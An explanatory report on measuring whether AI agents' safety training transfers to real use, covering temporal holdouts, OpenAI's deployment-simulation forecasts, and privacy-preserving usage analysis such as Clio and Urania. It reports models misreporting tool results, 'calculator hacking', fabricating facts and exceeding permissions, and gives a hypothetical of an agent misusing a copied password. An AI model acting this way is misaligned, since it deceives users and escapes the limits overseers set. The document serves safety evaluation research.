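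They also require a realistic proportion of malware in the test. MaMaDroid's original publication reported a score of up to 0.99, higher than the best published scores of the other two classifiers, but 86% of the apps in that test were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of both the training and the test apps malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with a random split and 0.96 with the time-ordered one, so the effect of time almost disappeared. A program that called every app malicious would score about 0.95 on such a test. Similarly, if agents should refuse nearly every task in a test set, an agent that refused everything would do well, and the test could hide the fact that its safety training hadn't carried over.

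Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and call the average of these scores the area under time. Monthly scores would be useful for agents too, since a gradual decline after the freeze suggests that the work is changing slowly, while a sudden drop may coincide with a new product feature. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even classifiers that researchers keep retraining may not perform consistently over time.

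The decline was much smaller in the jailbreak study. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and never updated it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end of the next nine months. The data cover February to December 2023 and include 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, but only the harmless prompts and about 900 of the jailbreaks are real dated examples. The team simulated the rest by drawing ten JailbreakChat exploits a day, half the time based on their popularity and half the time based on how fast their popularity was growing, so the speed of change partly reflects that assumption. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

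Both studies tested classifiers, not agents. A classifier's error doesn't necessarily lead to harm, since the model behind it may still refuse the request. The size of the decline in either study therefore can't be applied to an agent's safety training. The design does carry over, as does the finding that a random split can hide a difference between two systems that later cases reveal.

### Rolling benchmarks and the scarcity of safety tests

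Several groups now run rolling benchmarks of coding ability, which add new tasks as they appear. The pipeline of Badertdinov and colleagues collects bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, together with the change that fixed each bug. It keeps a task only if the project's tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The agent has to produce a fix that passes those tests.

Finding enough fresh tasks is difficult. The SWE-rebench leaderboard for February 2026 had 57 problems, with Claude Opus 4.6 in first place at 65.3%. The top seven entries were within 3 percentage points, or less than two problems, of each other. The organisers also changed the method that month, for example by removing a limit of 80 steps per task, so the scores are not directly comparable with January's. The next update combined March, April and part of May into a batch of 110 tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench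 Leaderboard* (2026). Larger batches give more precise scores, but their oldest tasks are less fresh by the time anyone uses them.

A window of tasks also goes out of date as developers release new models. The February table includes a version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026, which is later than every task in the window, so its 62.8% result counts as possibly contaminated under the leaderboard's own rule.

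LiveCodeBench is no longer a temporal holdout for any model released in 2026, because its updates stopped and its newest problems date from 2025. It had 511 problems in May 2024 and later grew to more than 1,000. On 1 September 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 90.52%, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026). Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the ceiling. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with continuing updates from programming contests and olympiads.

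Few published tests of agent safety appear to divide their cases by date. Recent work more often divides them by type of harm. *Membrane* (2026), which proposes a self-updating safety memory for defending agents, splits 208 harmful behaviours from the AgentHarm benchmark into 32 for training and 176 for evaluation, with no overlap. It similarly splits 400 behaviours from HarmBench into 80 and 320. But it uses the same six attack methods to turn the behaviours in both parts into jailbreaks, so the evaluation tests new harmful requests combined with familiar attacks. For AgentHarm, the evaluation scores whether the model describes the harmful action, not whether it carries the action out.

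OpenAI built some tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, which is late enough, but it invented the cases instead of collecting them from real use. The forecast of GPT-5.4's failure rates by Williams and colleagues, described in the next section, comes closer to the evidence needed to support a claim that safety training carries over.

### The costs of waiting

A temporal holdout can't help a developer decide whether to release a model if the cases only arise after the release. The office developer has to wait until 30 September for its last test task and then needs several weeks for grading, so it gets the results more than three months after the freeze, when it may be about to replace the agent.

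Some labels take even longer to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps from after 2016, partly because earlier research had found that antivirus programs take about a year to agree on whether an app is malicious. Harm from an agent can also surface late, which would make an early count too low. For example, a customer might discover only at the end of the year that the agent sent a file to the wrong person.

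A late result can still inform the next release. If the last version's reduction was 90% on old cases and 62.5% on new ones, about 69% of the measured effect carried over. If the next version shows a 95% reduction on old cases, the developer might plan on about 66% in use until new cases arrive. This adjustment is crude and based on a single earlier model, but it is more cautious than assuming the full 95%.

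Publishing the cases creates another problem, because the next model may train on them. Andriushchenko (2026) released 860 past tasks from the *SWE-rebench leaderboard* in monthly sets that anyone can run. The original pipeline also produced 21,336 public tasks that Badertdinov and colleagues recommend for reinforcement learning. A model trained in late 2026 may therefore have trained on tasks that were a fair test for models from the start of the year. The office developer could avoid this by keeping its 4,000 tasks private, but then outsiders could not check the result, and repeated use would gradually turn the tasks into a development set.

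## Replaying ordinary usage through the new model

A temporal holdout comes too late to affect a release. Before release, though, the developer has records of what people asked the previous model to do. Deployment simulation uses those records to forecast how often the candidate model will fail in use. After release, the developer checks the forecast against new conversations. Williams and colleagues tested the method mainly on ChatGPT, so there is much more evidence about how well it works for chat than for agents.

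### From an old conversation to a forecast

The developer first draws user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic in the product it wants to simulate. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and deletes the rest. A conversation with thirty user messages is thirty times as likely to be drawn as a conversation with one, so the forecast gives prevalence per response, not per conversation or per customer.

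The candidate then writes the next response to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the real product. Suppose a customer asked the previous version of the office agent to book a room, the agent booked it, and the customer then wrote "now put it in Dana's calendar too". If the developer samples that second message, the booking stays in the prefix as the previous version made it, and the candidate decides only what to do about Dana's calendar.

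Next, an automated audit searches the simulated responses for kinds of failure not yet on the developer's list, and the developer adds any important ones. The developer then freezes the grader's instructions for each kind of failure. The forecast is the share of simulated responses that the grader flags, with no further adjustment.

Once the model is in use, the developer runs the same graders on a sample of its real responses. Williams and colleagues judge the forecast by whether the list omitted an important kind of failure, whether the forecast correctly predicted if each listed failure would become more common or less common, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

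They write X→Y for model X answering prefixes from the deployment of model Y. The arrow doesn't follow the order in time: GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2 means that the newer model answers the older model's users. If D_Y is the distribution of prefixes in Y's deployment, then in the notation introduced earlier for failure rates

forecast = r(X, D_Y)

outcome = r(X, D_X).

Both use the same model and differ only in the prefixes. Assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one means using r(Y, D_Y) instead. X→X, in which a released model answers its own users' prefixes again, is also useful. The model and prefixes then match those in real use, so any large gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the replay itself.

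The later check is better separated from training than the forecast is. The forecast's prefixes come from real conversations that predate the release, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so some of those conversations could have been in the candidate's training data. For the later check, OpenAI samples responses from use after the release, so that sample is a temporal holdout.

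### Origins and design of the GPT-5 study

Williams, Raymond and Carroll described an earlier form of the method in December 2025, in a post on OpenAI's alignment blog called *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. OpenAI piloted the method at the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the earlier research could predict whether the true rate of a failure would rise very significantly. That research had also reported two deceptive habits in GPT-5.1: asking for needless confirmation and "calculator hacking".

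OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This is the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied, and in GPT-5.1 it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. The audit also found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's launch, so OpenAI could have detected it before release. But the researchers already knew about it when they ran the simulation, and they call the result limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of failure.

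The 2026 study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, among other things. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern misalignment and evaluation awareness, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 served as the grader and labelled only the last response in each conversation. Three of the four models had a predecessor whose prefixes they could answer, which gives 60 forecasts, one for each kind of failure per model.

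A forecast is useful only if it beats simpler methods, and the study compares it with two. One is Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already uses for system cards and launch decisions. It consists of real conversations in which earlier models responded badly, and it covers nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content. Failures are far more common on this test than in ordinary use. For example, GPT-5.2 produced harassment on 19% of the test's harassment prompts but in 0.056% of responses in ordinary use.

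To forecast the real rate q from a test score x, Williams and colleagues fitted the line log q = α log x + β separately for each kind of failure, using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Each line has two unknowns and only three data points, so the forecasts are fragile. For example, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, and the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 11.4.

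The other alternative is to assume that each failure will be exactly as common as it was with the last model. This requires only measurements the developer already has. It can't predict whether a failure will become more or less common, but it is hard to predict more accurately when failure rates change little.

### Predicting which failures become more common

The best-known result concerns disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

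This advantage is smaller than it sounds because three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts are ties. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test did not predict a direction. Without those three cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, and the remaining difference comes from two cases involving help with violent crime. For the 14 changes smaller than 1.5×, deployment simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

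Nine of the 13 cases also come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released before the researchers simulated their launches. Deployment simulation was right in all four of the remaining cases, which come from GPT-5.4, and Challenging Prompts was right in two. Over all 20 kinds of failure, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, deployment simulation gave the right direction for 84% of the changes of at least 1.5×. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported 92% (12 of 13) without mentioning how few cases that was based on.

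A simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall even when its estimates of the rate are wrong. This is because the prediction compares two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the candidate, and an error that affects both in the same way largely cancels out. For hate in GPT-5.4, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 responses, and the real one rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation predicted the increase but underestimated the new rate by about a third. It got one of the 13 directions wrong, for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 while the real one rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

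### Predicting how often each failure occurs

Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's post, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For a real rate of 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

Both figures are less impressive when compared with those from a simple baseline, which assumes that the new model will fail at the same rates as the last one. Some failures are a hundred times as common as others in any model, so a forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for the baseline, and the median errors are about 1.47× and 1.53×. Deployment simulation has the larger worst error, a factor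 of 21 compared with about 5.

Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had chosen a stricter comparison. For each kind of failure, they calculated how improbable the observed number of failures would be if a given forecast were true (the negative log-likelihood), so a lower score is better. Let q be the observed rate, p the simulated forecast and b the last model's rate, all per 100,000 responses. For failures this rare, the difference between the two scores, also per 100,000 responses, is very nearly

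q × ln(b/p) + p − b.

A negative difference favours the simulation. The two kinds of failure below show how far apart the results can be.

| Per 100,000 responses | Lying about tools | Calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate, GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 11.0 |
| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 198.2 | 1.7 |
| Real rate, GPT-5.4 | 206.8 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, became more than three times as common. The simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who relied on the last model's rate would have missed the increase. The difference in scores is 206.8 × ln(65.0/198.2) + 198.2 − 65.0 = −97.4, the largest in the simulation's favour for any of the 20.

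Calculator hacking also became about three times as common, but the simulation forecast that it would almost disappear. Here the difference is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0 = 56.4 (57.0 with unrounded rates), so assuming no change would have given a much better forecast. Chance can't explain the miss, because 200,000 simulated responses would include about 70 cases at the real rate, while the forecast corresponds to three or four. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the real product. They also say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

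The largest error by this measure was instead in the forecast for fabricated facts, which was 127.2 against a real rate of 322.3. The forecast was off by a factor of only 2.5, but the difference in scores was 99.6 because this failure is so common. The score therefore gives more weight to accuracy about common failures, while a multiplicative error treats all failures alike. Neither measure accounts for how much harm a failure does.

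The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. To test the average, Williams and colleagues reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average difference favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual one did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that simulating the launch works better than assuming that nothing will change.

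They point out that the simulation does better than a "no change" forecast where it matters most. It had the smaller multiplicative error for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer can't know before release which failures will be in the first group. The comparison also favours the simulation by construction, because the error of a "no change" forecast is the size of the change, which is at least 1.5× for every failure in that group. Still, a developer worried about sudden increases has reason to look at both forecasts, since a "no change" forecast can never predict an increase.

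### What the researchers registered, and when

Williams and colleagues preregistered their study on 6 March 2026, publicly filing its predictions and tests before seeing the results. They say this was before GPT-5.4's release, but the system card is dated 5 March. Their measurement window, which was to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March, which also implies a 5 March release. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because no responses from that window existed yet on 6 March.

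On 20 April, the team filed new forecasts from a more realistic version of the replay, keeping the same kinds of failure, window and tests. The window had already closed, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. In its post, OpenAI calls these forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning that they were made after release.

The researchers later found two mistakes in their inputs. One was in the code that produced the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and fixing it improved those forecasts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They published the results for all three stages.

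| Stage | p-value against the last model's rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying error shows how much an average over 20 failures can depend on one of them. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts at a rate of 322.3, so the mistaken 74 made the "no change" forecast look much less accurate than it was. In the formula above, the error changes the difference for fabricated facts from about +100 to about −121. Correcting it accounts for the whole change in the average difference, from −7.8 in April to +3.2 in the final analysis.

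The final p-value against Challenging Prompts is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say nobody should call it confirmatory, since they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Their corrections made both rivals stronger, so there is no sign they were looking for a better result. But the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones they registered before the outcomes existed, did not significantly beat either rival.

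OpenAI had also published estimates in the system card on 5 March for the four kinds of disallowed content whose rates later changed by at least 1.5×. Each cell below gives the rate per 100,000 responses, first for GPT-5.2 and then for GPT-5.4.

| Failure | Card of 5 March | Forecast of 20 April | Real rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
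| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

The card's estimates had the right direction for one of the four, and the April forecasts had it for all four. OpenAI doesn't state whether the card's figures are the ones the researchers registered a day later. But they were the figures available when it released the model, and OpenAI concluded from them that very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behaviour were unlikely. Extremism actually became more than five times as common, and calculator hacking and lying about tools each became about three times as common, although all three remained rare. Whether these increases refute OpenAI's conclusion depends on what "very significant" means, which the card doesn't define numerically.

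The improvement from March to April suggests that a more realistic replay makes better forecasts, but the problem remained at the next launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published three days after the April forecasts, also included estimates from replayed conversations but called the process "still experimental". When GPT-5.4 answered its own users' prefixes again, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, sometimes by a lot.

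### Using a replay to test safety training

GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2 in more than its safety training, so testing whether the training's effect carries over requires replaying the same prefixes through two versions of one model, with and without that training. Suppose the office developer replays 20,000 customer requests, counting each as one task, and the agent exceeds its permissions in 240 of them without the training and in 60 with it. The training then prevents 75% of these failures, compared with 97.5% in the developer's own simulated offices, where the failure rate fell from 20% to 0.5%. Most of the benefit carried over to customers' requests, but a customer who relied on the advertised 97.5% would expect 2.5% of the original failures to remain, and the actual share would be 25%, ten times as many.

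The replay can be less accurate for this comparison than for a forecast. If it misses a third of each version's failures, the 75% figure is unaffected. The figure would be wrong if the replay missed a larger share of one version's failures than of the other's, for instance because the trained version checks permissions with a tool that doesn't work properly in the replay. Running the trained version on its own users' prefixes after release, and comparing the result with its real failure rate, would show what share of that version's failures the replay misses.

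Replaying one response at a time is a more serious limitation for agents. Suppose the new version copies an administrator's password into its notes during one request and uses it to open a locked folder during the next, while the old version did neither. Each prefix contains only what the old version did, so the password isn't in the notes when the new version receives the second request, and it can't use it to open the folder. The grader might count copying the password as a failure, but only if its instructions cover that. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for chat, where most of the 20 failures can occur within a single answer, but it doesn't show that the same is true for agents.

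The prefixes also reflect what people asked of the old model. Customers who learned that the previous office agent couldn't handle travel bookings would have stopped asking for them, so a replay of their requests would include few bookings even if the new version does them well. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are evidence that this matters little between similar models in one chat product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same when a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

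OpenAI has begun to apply the method to agents. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took prefixes from its employees' coding work and had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue each one. Another model simulated the tools that would have interacted with live systems. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. The more frequent failures included ignoring a user's limits on what code to change and taking action when the user only asked a question. About 0.01% of responses from each model reached the second-highest of the five severity levels, and none reached the highest.

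This design is close to what a test of agentic safety training needs, since both models face the same real tasks. The later replay for GPT-6 Astra covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But the published check on the agent method compares GPT-5.4's simulated failures with its real ones, so it tests the quality of the replay and not whether replaying an old agent's tasks can forecast a new agent's behavior. The ChatGPT study did test that kind of forecast for chat.

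## Protecting users' privacy, and what that removes from the data

Deployment simulation depends on records of customers' requests, which can contain medical questions, contracts and passwords. A developer can protect customers by asking for consent, deleting names, letting only machines read the records, publishing only totals, or rewriting the cases. Each of these also changes what the test can detect. The records in which an agent could do the most harm often need the most protection, so they are more likely to be removed or altered.

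### Consent and exclusions

OpenAI's ChatGPT study covered only part of the company's traffic, and Williams and colleagues say their failure rates best represent that part. They didn't measure how the exclusions affect the rates, so the table's last column is a judgement about what would happen if someone used such data to support a claim about agents.

| Left out | What is lost with it | Likely effect on an agent's estimated failure rate |
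|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out | People with confidential work | Too low for leaks of sensitive data |
| Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history | Requests people don't want on record | Too low for misuse, little effect for office work |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Company rules, shared folders, colleagues with different permissions | Too low for exceeding permissions, unless administrators restrict the agent tightly |
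| API traffic, from developers' own products | Unusual instructions and tools, often with nobody watching each step | Too low |
| Codex | Long coding tasks with tools | Unknown, because much of the relevant population is missing |
| File attachments | Long documents, other people's data, instructions hidden in a file | Too low |
| OpenAI employees | Expert users, some of whom probe the model on purpose | Probably more accurate for customers |

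Most of these exclusions would make an agent look safer than it is. The attachment exclusion had a technical cause, so a better pipeline could remove it without changing the privacy rules.

Anthropic's published research on usage has a similar gap. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for studying conversations with Claude, and the published results leave out all business and API customers. A 2026 pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system also left them out. Its sample from the coding agent Claude Code came only from consumers who had opted in, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

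An evaluator can at least calculate how high the failure rate among the missing customers would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose customers who account for 60% of the office agent's tasks agree to testing, and the agent exceeds its permissions in 0.2% of those tasks. If u is the failure rate in the other 40%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × u. This exceeds the claimed 1% only if u is above 2.2%, which is eleven times the rate among customers who agreed. A gap that large would be surprising if the customers who refused resemble the rest, but less surprising if they are mostly banks with strict rules.

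As with OpenAI's forecasts, conversations that users agree to share may already be in the training data. In its notice on model training, Anthropic lists three groups of user conversations it may train on: those submitted as feedback, those flagged for violating its usage policy, and those from users who opted in. An evaluator who uses all three groups should report them separately, because complaints and suspected misuse are likely to contain more failures than ordinary use.

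### Removing identifiers from an agent's records

Before running its evaluations, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifiable information from the conversations. This may matter little in a chat, because good advice about a rash rarely depends on the patient's name. For an agent, the right behaviour often depends on names. If an assistant may open Dana's mailbox but not Priya's, and a filter turns both names into "[NAME]", neither the agent nor the grader can tell which mailbox is off limits. Giving each person a different false name solves this, but only if the filter makes the same substitution in every message, email address, calendar entry and file path.

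Deleting passwords can remove the test. If a filter deletes the administrator's password that the office agent would have found in a log file, the agent has no chance to misuse it and passes. The evaluator needs to replace the password with a made-up one that works in the copy of the customer's system.

Longer agent records also make leaks more likely. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. Suppose a filter has a 0.1% chance of missing each identifying detail, independently of the others. A chat with three such details then has about a 0.3% chance of leaking at least one. For a trajectory with 300, the chance is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

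Many of those details belong to people who never gave consent. According to a copy of Anthropic's privacy policy kept by ConductAtlas, a user's inputs include agent sessions and material from connected applications. One user's consent may therefore bring other people's emails or an employer's source code into the data.

OpenAI's replay of coding work avoided much of this problem by using its own employees' records. The roughly 120,000 trajectories came from the records for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, including untracked files, which the project's version history doesn't cover. Developers often keep passwords in such files, so few customers would hand them over. However, the result describes engineers at only one AI company, and the need for complete records may have favoured self-contained tasks.

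### How Clio turns conversations into summaries

A developer can have only machines read the records instead of cleaning them. In the ChatGPT study, a model graded the responses and OpenAI published only aggregate rates. This works for failures already on a list. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns nobody has listed.

A small model first summarizes a fixed set of attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. Tamkin and colleagues call these attributes facets. The model has instructions to omit private information, so "move Dana's scan to Friday" might become "reschedule a medical appointment". Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups summaries whose numbers are close together. Clio discards any group, or cluster, with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

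Next, a larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details. Finally, a model rates the descriptions for privacy on a scale from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the clusters that fail. Analysts see the descriptions arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, but not the conversations.

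In a trial on 5,000 conversations, the auditing model found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. In another trial, Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the correct topic out of 20. This is weak evidence of its accuracy on failures because, according to Anthropic's guidance for researchers, the published accuracy figures cover only the topic of a conversation, not judgements about the model's behaviour.

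The guidance also advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. A question about what Claude did wrong, with no option to answer "nothing", will lead Claude to find a fault in every conversation. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, so one in which an agent books a trip, files the expenses and opens a forbidden folder will probably count as travel. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories, which amounts to using an ordinary grader.

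Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In the 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to real conversations with Claude, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic also altered or withheld clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. These clusters made up less than 5% of each study, but they are among the most useful cases for safety testing.

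### Tests of whether the summaries leak

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to expose what another user had said. Each test added one invented medical chat to 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the age, gender and one symptom of the patient in that chat, and tried to learn the disease.

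With Claude models running the system, the attack succeeded for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known facts alone. Leaks became rarer with more data. Among 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease for only 2% of patients, but was right each time. The researchers left the final audit out of these runs, tested it separately and found it unreliable.

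They also found the patient's gender in 53% of the first-stage summaries and the disease in 49%. This is consistent with the 1.5% reported by Tamkin and colleagues, who counted information as private only if it could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. A disease and a gender would not usually identify a patient on their own, but they may be enough for someone who already knows the patient.

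Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. It publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Kairouz also helped develop a rival system, Urania. The dispute is mostly about who could carry out the attack, and neither side claims that the protections carry a mathematical guarantee.

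Anthropic also gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's published clusters. The team identified nobody, but it matched one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description was so distinctive. Such leaks are a particular concern with agents because their records contain a lot of text from tools. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will protect users better but also hide more of the rare cases.

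### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy provides the guarantee that Clio lacks. It limits how much any one conversation can affect what a system publishes. Let A be the procedure that turns a collection of conversations into published results, and let S and S′ be two collections that differ by one conversation. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every possible set of results E,

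Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller privacy parameter ε gives stronger protection. Adding your conversation can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. These limits are for δ = 0, where δ is a small allowance for exceeding them.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, adds random noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. In the remaining clusters, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's summary using only the top keywords. Because this second model never sees the conversations, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend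 on it leaving out private details.

The researchers compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified, unprotected version of Clio, using a public collection of chats.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy protection | No privacy protection | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. The separate values of ε add up, including 1 for the cluster sizes. The strictest setting has a total of 4, which means that adding or removing one record could change the probability of a given output by a factor of about 55. The loosest has a total of 16, which allows a factor of almost nine million. Making the keyword list adds another 1 to each total. These are worst-case limits and actual leakage may be far smaller,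 but the setting that kept most of the topics has a very weak formal guarantee.

Even so, a model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Each comparison gave the judge one conversation and its two summaries, so it could not detect that a topic had disappeared from the collection. For a safety test, the missing topics matter more than the wording of those that remain. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which from their evaluation.

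*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since applied Urania to requests for image generation. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer private system, notes that most earlier work on discovering new categories publishes each attribute separately. An evaluator with separate counts of urgent tasks and permission breaches can't tell whether the breaches happen in urgent tasks, so they can't adjust a failure rate for a customer with a different mix of tasks.

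### A failure in ten of a million conversations

Suppose the office agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person in 10 of 1,000,000 conversations. That is one in 100,000, twice the rate of the rarest behaviour OpenAI says its replays can be expected to measure. A good grader reading all the conversations would find about ten cases.

Annamalai and colleagues give 50 as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, Clio would discard the ten cases even if they formed a cluster of their own. They would more likely be scattered among clusters about expenses, contracts and travel, and Clio describes each cluster by what most of its conversations have in common. At the same failure rate, the developer would need 5,000,000 conversations to get 50 cases, and Clio would have to put all 50 in the same cluster. Anthropic now merges some clusters that are too small, but the broader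 label might not mention the ten cases.

To protect privacy, a system can add random noise to a count before publishing it. For a single count with privacy parameter ε, the noise has scale 1/ε. With ε = 1, the noise is nearly always between −3 and 3, so a count of 10 is still distinguishable from zero. But if the developer publishes counts for 20 kinds of failure and wants a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of only 0.05. The scale rises to 20, which puts the noise between about −60 and 60 in 95% of cases. A true count of 10 would appear as zero or less nearly a third of the time, while a count of 10,000 would hardly change.

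Like Urania, this protects only one conversation at a time. Protecting everything a customer said across 20 conversations would take twenty times as much noise again.

Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. A developer testing whether safety training carries over can similarly count failures on the full records, with access tightly restricted, and apply the privacy protections only to what it publishes.

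### Rewriting private cases

Cluster descriptions and noisy counts can't be replayed through a new model. To share usable cases, a developer can have a language model rewrite each private one, keeping the sequence of events but inventing new people, companies and documents. This protects customers only if the rewrite leaves no unusual combination of circumstances that could identify them. It also means the test cases are again partly written by a model, which may remove the ambiguity that made the agent fail.

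Clio's trials offer indirect evidence that models write poor versions of harmful cases. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude invent conversations on worrying topics, and Clio sorted 84% of them correctly, compared with 94% of ordinary ones. They attribute the gap partly to Claude's evasiveness, which lowered the quality of the text, and partly to overlapping categories. Claude worked from lists of topics, so a model with a real case to follow might do better.

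Rewritten cases may also look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. They didn't try rewritten cases, but a developer could run the same check on its own rewritten cases.

The office developer can also measure the effect on the transfer claim. Suppose it runs 500 private cases and their rewritten versions on its own secure systems and gets the following numbers of failures.

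| Cases | Without safety training | With safety training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 30 | 75% |
| Rewritten | 96 | 12 | 87.5% |

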